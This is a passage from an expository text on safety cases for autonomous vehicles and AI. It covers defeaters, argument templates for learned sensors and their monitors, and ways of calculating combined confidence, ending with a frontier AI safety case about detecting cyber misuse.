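The engineers may instead find that the defeater is wrong. For example, they might photograph dark coats under the taxi's real headlights and discover that the simulated coats are dimmer than the real ones. This finding is a second defeater, which defeats the first. The camera claim regains its earlier support, and the developer keeps the exchange on file for later reviewers who raise the same concern about headlights. The second defeater must contain a new reason, because denying the first would only repeat the original claim.

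The developer can also accept a defeater as a remaining risk. For example, the camera and the lidar could both fail at once. The developer cannot rule this out, but it can estimate how often it would happen and how much harm would follow, and record why it considers the risk tolerable. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires every defeater to be refuted or accepted in this way before a case can be complete. Once the developer accepts a defeater, the claims above it can count as true, just as if it had been refuted, although the danger is still there. A reviewer therefore has to read the list of accepted risks as carefully as the argument, especially since the developer gains from accepting a risk that would be expensive to fix.

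Some safety engineers build the whole argument out of defeaters. In eliminative argumentation, as this is called, they start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason why it might be. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting every reason it might be false. In their example, an engineer shows that a newly installed electric light works by assuming it is faulty and then ruling out a bad bulb, a bad switch and bad wiring.

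This approach encourages people to look for problems, but the conclusion is only as good as the list of reasons for doubt. An engineer who checks the bulb, switch and wiring today may not ask whether the bulb will burn out next week. The developer must still argue that the list is complete, as in a decomposition by hazard. The number of defeaters found doesn't show how good the search was, because developers can raise the count with trivial variations. Bloomfield and Rushby would judge the search as engineers judge a hazard analysis, by the method's record and by how carefully people applied it.

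There is still little agreement on how to search for defeaters. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar and Hunter (2025) found the search unstructured and sorted defeaters into seven broad categories as a first step towards a standard method. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that developers still record defeaters inconsistently. In one of their examples, unexpected turbulence higher up would defeat the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. They propose a standard card for each defeater, on which the developer records who found it, why it matters, where it applies, what was done about it and what risk remains. They have tried the card on two case studies but not yet tested it with users.

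### Can a safety argument be deductive?

Rushby described safety arguments as inductive in 2015, and Assurance 2.0 is consistent with that. Even if every step is deductive, the argument starts from evidence about the world, which is never certain. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore describe the premises as "reasonable or plausible", and the conclusion can be no stronger than the premises. The dispute is over whether the steps from the evidence to the conclusion should be deductive.

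The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the term "natural language deductivism" to criticize the view that arguments should be deductive. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, her point was that people in ordinary debate use many good arguments that are not deductive, and treating these as failed proofs misrepresents them. An experienced engineer who says that a new brake is probably safe because it closely resembles ten earlier ones has given a good reason, but not a proof. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a safety case is not an ordinary debate. Its writers have months to state their assumptions, and forgetting one can be fatal.

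A more practical objection is that a developer can make any step deductive by adding the side claim "nothing else matters". This moves the doubt from the step to the side claim without reducing it. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves suggest a side claim of this kind, "something missing here", as a placeholder in unfinished arguments. In the taxi argument, the engineers can define day and night so that they cover all 24 hours, and anyone can check the definitions. The engineers cannot check in the same way that a list of hazards is complete. They can only show that competent people used a respected method to compile it, which is a good reason to trust the list but does not guarantee that it is complete.

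The rule is still useful, even though the objection is correct. A reviewer who reads "these are all the hazards" knows what to challenge, and the developer knows which evidence to collect. The rule helps more when the side claim is specific. An engineer can take measurements to check that "the simulated headlights are no brighter than the real ones", but wouldn't know what to measure for "the simulator is adequate".

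Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that some steps cannot credibly be made deductive, and ask developers to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Developers must mark and justify the remaining gaps. Goal Structuring Notation, the other main way of drawing safety cases, is less strict. It lets developers record challenges to an argument, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that its standard leaves experts to judge how much of the rest of the case a successful challenge affects.

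Machine learning makes the exceptions harder to avoid because, as Bloomfield and Rushby warn, a learned system may lack the structure and design that could support a claim about it. The taxi's developer has to infer how well the camera performs on the street from a sample of tests, and no sample guarantees the true rate of missed pedestrians. The developer can include the uncertainty in the claim itself, for example by claiming 95 per cent confidence that the camera misses at most 2 in 100 pedestrians. The step can then be deductive, provided that the side claim about fair sampling is true, but every claim higher up has to include the uncertainty too.

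## How is a complete safety case for an autonomous system laid out?

The taxi argument covered one function of one vehicle, and most of its branches were unfinished. A complete safety case also has to explain where the requirements came from, what the vehicle does when a sensor fails, and why it will still be safe after the next software update. In 2021 Bloomfield and colleagues published templates for a case of this scope, which they wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl. A template is a reusable piece of argument that a developer adapts to a particular system. The team had in mind a surveillance drone and a vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, but most of their guidance applies equally well to a taxi.

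The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, which here means that it meets its safety requirements well enough for the people responsible for the risk to sign it off. Three claims support it:

- The requirements capture everything the system must do to be safe.
- The system meets them when it enters service.
- It will go on meeting them.

The claim about the requirements is a side claim that justifies replacing "the system is safe" with "the system meets its requirements". If the requirements omit a danger, the system can meet all of them and still be unsafe.

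Five templates fill in the rest. The top claim of each one supports a claim higher up.

| Template | Its top claim | The higher claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The requirements capture everything needed for safety | The system is acceptably safe |
| Hazard analysis | The hazard analysis is complete and valid | The requirements are complete and valid |
| Safety monitor | A sensor and its monitor together behave as required | The system meets its requirements when it enters service |
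| Machine-learning sensor | The sensor behaves as required | The sensor and its monitor together behave as required |
| Adaptation and change | The system will go on meeting its requirements | The system is acceptably safe |

### Requirements

Bloomfield and colleagues ask the developer to show that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Well-defined requirements have only one reading, and engineers can test them, trace them to a need and build what they describe. A complete set covers every safety issue over the system's life, including maintenance and disposal. A set is valid if meeting it would make the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

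A set of requirements can have one of these qualities and lack another. "The taxi shall sound its horn within 0.2 seconds of detecting a pedestrian in its path" is well-defined, but it isn't valid as the main protection for pedestrians, because sounding the horn doesn't stop the taxi. A set with excellent requirements for braking and steering is still incomplete if no requirement covers a passenger opening a door in front of a cyclist.

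Nobody can write down in detail what a pedestrian looks like, so developers convey most of that requirement to a neural network through its training examples. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore treat the training data as detailed requirements and judge it by the same standards. If the box marking a pedestrian in a training image cuts off her legs, that requirement is badly defined. If the images include no wheelchair users, the requirements are incomplete.

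Good training data also has to represent the streets where the taxi will drive, which can conflict with the need to train the taxi on rare events. People seldom crawl across a road, so a representative sample might contain no examples of it. The developer may have to include such events far more often than they occur on real roads, and then justify the imbalance.

To find defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops in 2020 with experts from the Ministry of Defence, Dstl, the United States and Germany. The team lists 18 defeaters for the requirements template alone. One is that requirements are hard to trace into a neural network, so engineers can show that the network handles particular cases, but not that it handles every case of that kind.

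The suggested answers are to test more or to claim less. If the taxi's camera detects people at night only within 20 m, the developer could claim only that and limit the taxi to 25 mph after dark, so that it can stop in about 16 m. The narrower claim is easier to support, but the taxi is less useful, and the developer has to explain the new limit to whoever accepts the risk.

For ten of the defeaters in their tables, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest putting the system into limited service, for example when no established standard exists or when nobody can say how often a learned component will fail. Limited service reduces exposure and produces evidence, but the developer needs a safety case for it before that evidence exists. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They suggest assessing whether a period of higher risk is acceptable in return for what people would learn from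 it, and expect that this would require a quantitative model.

### Hazard analysis

The developer needs a good list of hazards to show that the requirements are complete. The hazard analysis template has three claims about what goes into the analysis: the criteria for judging risk are adequate, the method is suitable, and the analysts are competent. Another three are about the results, which should include all relevant accident scenarios, all credible causes and all potential controls.

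Analysts usually judge risk with a matrix that combines the severity of an accident with its likelihood. The likelihood is hard to estimate for machine learning, because developers measure accuracy on a set of images rather than failures per hour, and only some errors are dangerous. Mistaking a bus for a lorry will probably cause no harm, but mistaking a crouching child for a traffic cone could cause a death. Analysts can infer little about risk from an accuracy of 95 per cent until they work out which errors make up the other 5 per cent. If they can't do this, Bloomfield and colleagues advise them to assume the worst case.

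Removing the driver also changes the hazards. One fewer person in the vehicle can be hurt, but nobody is there to notice smoke or take the wheel, so the developer has fewer ways to control hazards. These controls can also introduce new hazards. For example, a nozzle that washes the camera might coat it with ice in freezing weather.

Analysts can use simulation to look for causes and accidents they haven't thought of. But the developer then has to justify relying on the simulator as well, and commercial simulators are often not designed for safety-critical work.

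The link between this template and the requirements template is weak because the argument that the requirements are complete relies on the list of hazards, which nobody can prove complete. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and ask only for proof that the analysts used all reasonable means. The top claim therefore has the same limit. A developer could have a second panel check the first, and a third check the second, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn against adding disproportionate complexity to address doubts about reviewers.

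### The sensor and its monitor

The next two templates cover how the system meets its requirements when it enters service. Bloomfield and colleagues pair the learned component with a safety monitor, which should be simpler and easier to assure. Nuclear power plants use protection systems based on the same principle.

The argument has three supporting claims: the sensor performs adequately, the guards detect when it doesn't, and the recovery action then makes the vehicle safe. It must also include a side claim to justify why these three are enough together.

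There are three types of guard:

- **Environment guards** check whether conditions suit the sensor. A light meter, for instance, can detect that it is too dark for a camera.
- **Health guards** check the learned component itself for signs that its current output is unreliable.
- **Behaviour guards** check inputs and outputs against known limits. One might reject a reading that has a pedestrian moving at 200 km/h.

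A light meter is easy to test, but subtler changes in the environment require subtler guards. In one method, engineers train a neural network to give a confidence value *c*, between 0 and 1, with each prediction *P*. During training they score the network on a mixture of its prediction and the correct answer *T*:

c*P* + (1 − c)*T*

If the correct answer is 1 and the prediction is 0.4, full confidence (*c* = 1) leaves the mixture at 0.4, while *c* = 0.5 raises it to 0.7. Because lowering confidence improves a poor score, the engineers penalize low confidence to keep the network from reporting it every time. After training, *c* tends to be low in unfamiliar surroundings. But *c* isn't a probability, so the engineers have to run tests to determine how low it can fall before the vehicle should react.

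A health guard can use attribution-based confidence instead. Software makes many slightly altered copies of an input, mostly changing the features that matter most to the answer, and counts how many copies still produce the same answer. If only 60 of 100 altered images still produce "pedestrian", the confidence is 0.6 and the answer is fragile. This method can't replace an environment guard, because a network never trained on horse-drawn carts might classify all 100 altered images of one as a van, giving the wrong answer a confidence of 1.0.

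The weakest part of the template is the link between the sensor and the guard. In a hypothetical test in clear weather, a guard catches 90 per cent of the camera's failures, so the developer expects it to miss 10 of every 100. On the road, however, half the camera's failures happen in fog, and the guard catches only 20 per cent of those because it relies on the same images. Of every 100 failures, it misses 45: 5 of the 50 in clear weather and 40 of the 50 in fog. The developer needs to know how well the guard works in the conditions where the camera fails, which may be very different from how well it works in general.

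Bloomfield and colleagues recommend giving the guard a different type of input and a separate computer. If some dependence remains, the developer should estimate it and include it in the calculation. A radar-based guard would help in fog, though it might still share the vehicle's power supply or GPS signal with the camera.

Some errors escape a guard even when it works perfectly. A camera might place a pedestrian 28 m ahead when she is 22 m ahead. Both distances are plausible, so a behaviour guard would not reject the wrong one. Tighter limits catch more errors but also cause more false alarms, and a taxi that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind. The developer must find limits that are both safe and practical, but such limits may not exist for some functions.

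If a monitor can't make one sensor good enough, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest relying on a model of the surroundings that combines several sensors. The vehicle predicts what each sensor should detect next and compares that with what the sensor detects. If only the forward cameras disagree with the prediction, low sun may be dazzling them. If most of the sensors disagree, something in the street has probably changed. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a majority of five independent sensors, each correct 90 per cent of the time, is correct 99.1 per cent of the time. Rain may do only limited damage, because it tends to cause inconsistent errors that the comparison reveals. An object missing from all the training data is more dangerous, because every sensor may overlook it in the same way.

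The template covers recovery in the least detail. The vehicle might correct its course, slow down or stop, and Bloomfield and colleagues do not develop the argument further because conventional software can control these actions and engineers already know how to assure it. They are right about the software, but choosing a safe place to stop can be much harder. A taxi that loses its sensors on a level crossing should not stop there, but it may need those sensors to find out where it is.

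The sensor has its own template, with two argument legs. In the development leg, the developer argues that the algorithm, software tools, data and training process were suitable. The trials leg rests on the sensor's performance in real and simulated tests. The development evidence provides a prior confidence, which the trial results raise or lower. Bloomfield and colleagues call the side claim that joins the legs "extremely important and technically challenging".

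One difficulty is that the tests measure different things. One example in the paper is YOLOv3, a widely used program for detecting objects in images. It can process at least 20 images a second on a collection of everyday photographs, which is useful evidence of its speed but little evidence of how well it would work on the taxi's streets. After training on traffic lights, it found 87 per cent of them. When engineers added GPS and a map of the lights, the combined system found every light in the test.

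Bloomfield and colleagues derive a much more modest example claim from that perfect score: with 60 per cent confidence, the system identifies 95 per cent of the traffic lights in the city of Vitoria. A perfect score on about 18 independent lights would support this claim, because a system that found only 95 per cent of lights would still have a 40 per cent chance of finding all 18 (0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.40). They describe their example claims as rather speculative.

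Scores for single images are also hard to convert into a risk on the road. A camera that misses red lights in 13 per cent of images may detect a particular light in the next image, or may miss it in every image because the sun is behind the light. Two of the defeaters for this template are that measures of machine-learning performance are hard to combine, and that no validated model exists for deriving a sensor's reliability from them. The suggested answers to both include further research, which a developer may not be able to finish before launch.

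### Changes after deployment

The claim that the system will keep meeting its requirements has its own template, because roads, laws and software all change. The developer must show that the agreed changes are the right ones, that engineers will make and deploy them correctly, and that the organisation can handle changes it hasn't yet foreseen. To justify each change, the developer largely repeats the requirements argument. A failed component needs an immediate response, a security update can take longer, and a new law may take years to come into force. Not updating can also be dangerous, for example after someone finds a serious flaw, so the developer must compare the risks of updating and not updating.

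After retraining a network, engineers should test whether it performs at least as well as before, both overall and separately for pedestrians, cyclists and other groups. In a large fleet, old and new versions may share the road for a while, so the developer has to consider how they interact.

An update to the sensor can also weaken the argument for its guard. If the guard uses a learned confidence value, engineers have to find a new threshold after every retraining, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this may be impractical. Attribution-based confidence depends less on the details of the network, so it suits systems that change often, though it may still need validating.

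The organisation's process for managing change will itself have to change, and so will the process for changing that process. Bloomfield and colleagues stop this regress at changes to the update process and its supporting infrastructure. They also allow a defeater to stay in the case if new tests reduce a doubt about an update without removing it, so that anyone who approves the update can see the remaining doubt.

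### Other ways to lay out a case

Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, organises its safety case around what a safe operator should be able to do. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) describes five principles. The vehicle must be proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, and resilient against misuse and unavoidable events. The company must continuously improve and be trustworthy. The claims cover the product, its development and its operation on the road, so legal and government relations staff contribute evidence alongside engineers.

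Aurora keeps one general framework and selects the claims that apply to each use. When a human sits in the cab to supervise, the case includes claims about hiring and training that person. For driverless operation, Aurora removes those claims and adds others, such as the claim that the truck can bring itself to a safe state after a fault. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) follows the same five principles and describes separate cases for trucks with and without human supervisors.

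This approach makes the company's responsibilities much clearer than the templates for Dstl do. Beuse and Lieu recommend naming one owner for each claim, because a claim that involves several departments can otherwise end up with no owner. They also found that UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, deliberately excludes road tests of prototypes under human supervision, so Aurora had to write its own claims about those tests.

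But Beuse and Lieu say little about why the lower claims are enough for the higher ones, and they describe no equivalent of side claims or defeaters. They also keep the wording general so that it lasts. One claim is that Aurora continually reviews "prevailing industry best practices and standards" and documents its adherence to them. Aurora can replace an outdated standard without rewriting this claim, but the claim could be true even if the standards were inadequate. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a developer could comply with every applicable standard for autonomous systems and still lack confidence that it had covered good practice, because such standards are few and mostly unproven.

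*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), focuses on the learned component. It divides the work into six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage ends with a standard argument that the developer fills in with the evidence from that stage. The method is mainly for networks trained on labelled examples before deployment.

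AMLAS shows in more detail than the sensor template how to turn a requirement for the vehicle into one for the network. In one example, the vehicle must identify pedestrians in their correct position when it is 50 m from a crossing. The network must then draw a box around each pedestrian that is at most 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. Engineers can measure this, but they need a separate requirement to limit how many pedestrians the network misses.

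The developer also logs the wrong outputs to expect from the network and must show that the rest of the vehicle can tolerate them. In another example, a car hands control back to its driver when the light falls below a set level. A driverless taxi has nobody to hand control to, so its developer would need a different response to low light.

AMLAS does not cover the whole vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues explicitly assume that the safety requirements given to the learned component are correct, and leave the justification for this to the wider safety case. A developer could therefore use AMLAS to fill in the sensor template, but would still need the requirements and hazard templates, or something like them, to support the assumption.

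York's later BIG argument, from 2025, covers the whole AI system. BIG stands for "balanced", "integrated" and "grounded". The developer has to consider safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity.

In *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026), Lee, Zhu and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO extend templates to AI in general, including systems that generate text or carry out tasks. They think earlier templates, including those for Dstl, cover too little. They sort the parts of a case into three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence, and accept that these categories overlap.

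Much of the work by Lee and colleagues concerns difficulties that a taxi developer has to a lesser degree. When a camera reports a pedestrian, someone can check whether a person was there. When an AI system assesses bids for a government contract, as in their case study, there may be no agreed right answer. The developer may then have to argue that the system is no worse than the one it replaces, which often nobody certified either. They also point out that a company using another firm's language model may not control its updates. A taxi company that trains its own network can decide when to change it.

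### Do templates help?

Engineers who start from a template are less likely to forget a whole branch of the argument and don't have to invent its structure. Reviewers can compare two cases more easily if both have the same layout. Lee and colleagues note that without shared terms, one team's "robustness claim" may mean something quite different from another's.

Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues give some practical evidence for this in *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, where they applied standard argument patterns to a prototype driverless all-terrain vehicle and an aircraft control system. The vehicle was already required to keep to its last good path after losing its GPS signal. To use the patterns, the researchers also had to state how the software could contribute to a collision, which gave them a specific failure to argue about: the software might fail to plan a safe path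 without GPS.

On the aircraft, a software monitor blocked any command that would break a set of safety rules. The patterns showed that tests of the monitor's parts checked them against their design, but nobody had yet shown that the design correctly captured the safety rules. The parts could therefore pass every test and still let a dangerous command through. Because the project was still in its early stages, the developers could fix such gaps cheaply. They also realised that much of their effort went into general quality work rather than specific hazards.

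These results are useful, but the people who reported them had also created the patterns. They didn't compare the teams with others working without patterns, so nobody can tell how many of the gaps an ordinary review would have found or how much time the patterns saved. The researchers who worked on the vehicle had never used the patterns and found them relatively easy to use. Even so, Hawkins and colleagues concluded that users needed clearer guidance on adapting them, especially for large and complex cases.

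The main worry about templates is that people fill them in without thinking. Bloomfield and colleagues describe two extremes. A template for a will needs only names and details because a lawyer has already done the thinking, while a word-processor template handles the routine parts and leaves the content to the writer. They wanted their own template to be "scaffolding" that helps developers work out and explain their reasoning. They judge a template partly by whether it guides users without stopping them from thinking further.

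Their diagrams could nevertheless encourage the habit they want to prevent. They say that the structure of the monitor argument is unremarkable and that the important reasoning is in the side claim. Yet they often omit side claims from the diagrams to save space, though they tell developers to add and justify them in a real case. Someone who copies the boxes and attaches a report to each one will have a case that looks complete but lacks the most important reasoning. A reviewer can check for this by seeing whether the side claims and defeaters include anything specific to the vehicle, such as the fog in its city or its type of camera.

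A mistake in a popular template can spread to every case based on it, although the wider review that Rushby recommends makes someone more likely to notice it. When Bloomfield and colleagues published their templates, they reported that a wide audience had received them well, but they had not yet applied them to a specific vehicle.

The paper acknowledges that its templates don't fully cover how people and AI share the work, the software libraries and computing platforms that learned components run on, or principles such as fairness and data protection. The monitor template also excludes deliberate attacks, for which the paper refers readers to separate security guidance.

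The omission of people matters especially for a driverless vehicle, because people are still involved in its operation. Aurora has remote specialists who may review a situation when a truck detects conditions it was not designed for. A developer with a similar arrangement would have to write its own argument that these specialists notice a truck's request for help, understand the situation and respond in time, even when several trucks need help at once.

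## How much confidence does a combined argument give?

A reviewer can accept every step of a safety case and still be surer of some claims than of others. Safety researchers call this degree of belief "confidence" and express it as the probability that a claim is true, so 99 per cent confidence leaves 1 per cent doubt. These probabilities are an assessor's judgements. Test results can inform them, but nobody can measure them directly.

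The less confidence we have in a safety case, the higher the expected crash rate, because the case may be wrong. The company with 500 robotaxis had to stay within 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. Suppose its cars have 0.4 injury crashes per million miles if its safety case is right and 4 if it is wrong. With 95 per cent confidence in the case, the expected rate is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.58, which is above the limit. With 99 per cent confidence, it is about 0.44, which is within the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe this way of adjusting a risk estimate for the chance that its supporting argument is wrong.

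### Claims that must all be true

Suppose a claim rests on ten lower claims, all of which must be true, and an assessor has 99 per cent confidence in each. If the lower claims are independent, meaning that finding one false would not change the assessor's confidence in the others, the assessor can multiply the ten figures. Confidence that all ten are true is then 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

An assessor who can't justify assuming the claims are independent can add up the doubts instead. Ten claims with 1 per cent doubt each give a total doubt of at most 10 per cent, so confidence is at least 90 per cent. The doubt reaches 10 per cent only if no two claims are ever false together. Any overlap reduces it, down to 1 per cent if all ten claims would be false in exactly the same circumstances.

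Both methods give low figures for large arguments. If an argument has 100 claims, each with 99 per cent confidence, multiplying the confidences gives 37 per cent and adding the doubts gives a lower bound of zero. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both methods in earlier versions of Assurance 2.0, but no longer recommend either for general use.

### Argument legs that support the same claim

A developer can also raise confidence by adding a separate argument leg for the same claim. If each of two legs leaves 10 per cent doubt and they are independent, together they leave 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. If they always fail together, the doubt stays at 10 per cent. Dependence can therefore cancel the whole benefit of the extra leg, whereas it reduced the doubt when all the claims had to be true.

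Engineers had already used two-legged arguments, for example for the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear power station, but they had no theory of how much confidence the extra leg added. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) was an early attempt to develop a formal one.

One of their examples is a protection system that should fail less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. About 4,600 tests without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that it meets this target, provided that the tests represent real use. If the assessor is only 99 per cent sure that they do, the total doubt roughly doubles, from 1 to 2 per cent. More tests would reduce only the half that comes from chance. To reduce the half that comes from the assumption about real use, the developer needs a different kind of evidence.

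One leg of the combined argument could be a mathematical proof that the software matches its formal specification. The proof assumes that the specification correctly describes what the system should do. Bloomfield and Littlewood give each leg's assumption a 90 per cent chance of being true. They also suppose a shorter series of tests, which leaves 10 per cent doubt even if the tests are representative.

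- **Testing alone** leaves 19 per cent doubt: 10 per cent from the assumption, plus a tenth of the remaining 90 per cent.
- **Proof alone** leaves 10 per cent doubt, all of it from the assumption.
- **Both legs, with independent assumptions,** leave 19 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1.9 per cent.

If the two assumptions are instead always false together, the doubt is 10 per cent and the tests add nothing to the proof. If they are false together half the time, the doubt is 5.5 per cent.

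Bloomfield and Littlewood think full independence is unlikely. If engineers discover that the tests did not represent real use, they have reason to suspect that the team misunderstood the system in other ways and may have written the wrong specification. Even a large and varied community can share its mistakes. They cite research showing that physicists around the world, who constantly check one another's work, were overconfident for more than a century about how accurately they knew constants such as the speed of light.

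A developer can try to choose legs with different weaknesses, so that one is likely to hold where the other fails. In theory this could work even better than using independent legs. But each leg would have to rely on weaker assumptions and would probably need more evidence to compensate.

The legs can also depend on each other through the evidence. A single test failure disproves the proof's conclusion that the software has no faults of that kind. The developer might still be able to rely on the testing leg alone, because one failure among about 6,600 tests gives 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

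### How good news can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright studied the combination of testing and proof in more detail in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007). They built a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which uncertain quantities depend on which others, with probabilities for each dependency. The claim is again that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands.

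In Littlewood and Wright's model, engineers verify the system against a specification and also test it. An "oracle", which may be a person or a program, decides whether each test result is correct. People usually derive the oracle from the specification, so an error in one is likely to affect the other. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that any system passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

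Littlewood and Wright give an example in which each leg alone leaves 12 per cent doubt and both together leave 4.5 per cent. That is a useful gain, though multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4 per cent. The gain also depends on an odd choice of numbers. The oracle has a 71 per cent chance of being correct if the specification is wrong, but only 38 per cent if the specification is right, which is the opposite of what Littlewood and Wright expect in practice. In another of their examples, errors in the specification and the oracle tend to occur together. Verification alone then leaves 12 per cent doubt and testing alone leaves 7.4 per cent, and adding verification to the testing only reduces the doubt to 6.2 per cent.

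Adding a successful verification to successful tests can even lower confidence. In one example, the assessor starts with 80 per cent confidence. A successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6 per cent, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96 per cent. But if the system passes both, confidence is only 96.7 per cent, which is lower than after the tests alone.

The reason is easier to see by counting systems in an imaginary group of 100,000 that have all passed the tests, mixed in the proportions that the assessor's beliefs imply.

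1. **After the tests,** about 99,958 systems have a correct specification, and almost all of these meet the target. The other 42 have a wrong specification and a wrong oracle, so their tests could not have revealed a failure. Of these, 37 miss the target. Confidence is therefore 99,963 out of 100,000, or 99.96 per cent.
2. **Verification against a correct specification** is very strict. It rejects almost any system with a fault, including the many that fail far less often than 1 in 1,000 times. The assessor believes that few systems are perfect, so only about 1,090 of the 99,958 pass.
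3. **Verification against a wrong specification** rejects nothing, so all 42 of the other systems pass.
4. **After both legs,** about 1,132 systems remain, and 37 of them miss the target. That is 3.3 per cent, so confidence has fallen to 96.7 per cent.

Verification removed nearly 99,000 good systems and none of the bad ones. It would have been more useful without the tests, which had already eliminated the many unreliable systems with correct specifications that verification would have removed.

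Successful tests alone can also reduce confidence. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure lower it from 99.6 to 66.8 per cent, because such a long run of successes makes the assessor suspect that the oracle is missing failures.

Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the beliefs behind these examples look unrealistic, and they don't know whether real experts would hold them. They also searched for a case in which successful tests lower confidence after a successful verification, and found none. Still, anyone who combines two legs should look for a mistake that could make both succeed and collect separate evidence about it, which here means checking the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby include such a check in a similar network, where engineers first confirm that the specification is suitable for testing. Using probabilities that Bloomfield and Rushby made up to illustrate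 the method, the check reduces the chance that incorrect software passes its tests from 33 to 13 per cent.

### Choosing the right calculation

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 method replaces the single formula they used for every step with rules that depend on how the lower claims relate to one another. At each step, the assessor considers all the ways the higher claim could be false and estimates how many of them, weighted by probability, the lower claims rule out. The table applies each rule to three lower claims with 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence.

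| How the lower claims relate | Rule | Confidence in the higher claim |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse: they rule out the same concerns by independent means | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
| Containing: one rules out everything that the others do | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Partitioned: each deals with a separate part of the concerns | Average them, weighted by each part's share of the risk (here 50, 20 and 30 per cent) | 86% |
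| Cumulative: each depends on the ones before it | Multiply the confidences, judging each as if the earlier claims were true (here 90, 89 and 95 per cent) | 76.1% |
| Unknown, but all must be true | Add the doubts | At least 55% |

Similar levels of confidence in the individual claims can therefore give a combined confidence of anything from 55 to 99.7 per cent, depending on how the claims are related. Mistaking one relationship for another can cause a larger error than misjudging a single claim by several percentage points.

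The invented taxi from earlier shows how the calculation works over two levels. The developer claims that the taxi detects pedestrians well enough by day and by night. Track tests and simulation support the night claim.

1. **Combine the night evidence.** The assessor has 90 per cent confidence from the track tests and 80 per cent from the simulation. If the legs are diverse, the doubt is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so confidence is 98 per cent.
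2. **Include the side claim.** The assessor is 95 per cent sure that the legs really are independent. Confidence in the night claim is 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1 per cent.
3. **Combine day and night.** Confidence in the day claim is 96 per cent, and 70 per cent of the risk arises by day. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.931 = 95.1 per cent.
4. **Include the other side claim.** The assessor is 98 per cent sure that the definitions of day and night leave nothing out, such as sunset. The final figure is 0.951 × 0.98 = 93.2 per cent.

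Multiplying by confidence in a side claim assumes that the evidence counts for nothing if the side claim is false. That is reasonable for a missing part such as sunset, but too harsh for independence. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with 95 per cent confidence from testing, 90 per cent from an analysis of the code, and 90 per cent in the side claim that the two are diverse. The combined confidence is just under 90 per cent, lower than either testing or code analysis gives alone. The calculated figure is better treated as a cautious lower limit, because the tests would still justify 95 per cent confidence even if the code analysis added nothing.

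The weighted average has the opposite problem, because it gives too much confidence in the developer's claim. The taxi's developer claims that detection is good enough both by day and by night. Confidence in that can't be higher than confidence in the night claim alone, which is 93.1 per cent, yet the average in the third step is 95.1 per cent. The average suits a claim about a single encounter with a pedestrian, which happens either by day or by night. The developer should either reword the claim to be about a single encounter or use a rule for claims that must all be true.

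For more complicated relationships, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building a Bayesian belief network for the particular step. People have to construct it themselves, because a safety case diagram does not show which doubts are linked.

### A test on a frontier AI safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the older Assurance 2.0 calculations to a case about cyber misuse of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models. The developer argues that the model cannot give attackers significant help. Nobody can test for kinds of attack that no one has thought of, so part of the case relies on monitoring after release. The developer claims that it can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days.

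Three lower claims support it: monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more days, and the developer takes the model offline within one day of finding that the main safety claim no longer holds. Each has a side claim about its evidence, and another side claim covers the step that combines the three lower claims, which makes seven components in all.

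Barrett and colleagues illustrated the method by giving the components hypothetical confidences between 60 and 90 per cent. Multiplying these gives 17 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim, and adding the doubts gives a lower bound of zero. The team calculated that reaching 95 per cent would require about 99.3 per cent confidence in every component, by either method.

They doubt a developer could reach this level of confidence. The assessor would have to judge future attacks, the behaviour of several teams, and AI systems that researchers only partly understand. The seven components are also a small part of the whole case, so the full argument would require even higher confidence in each one. For the most serious harms, even 95 per cent may not be enough.

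Part of the difficulty comes from the way confidence is calculated. Barrett and colleagues note that a more thorough case with more claims tends to score lower than a vague one. They suggest that diverse arguments for the same claim might help, but leave open whether developers can reach very high confidence.

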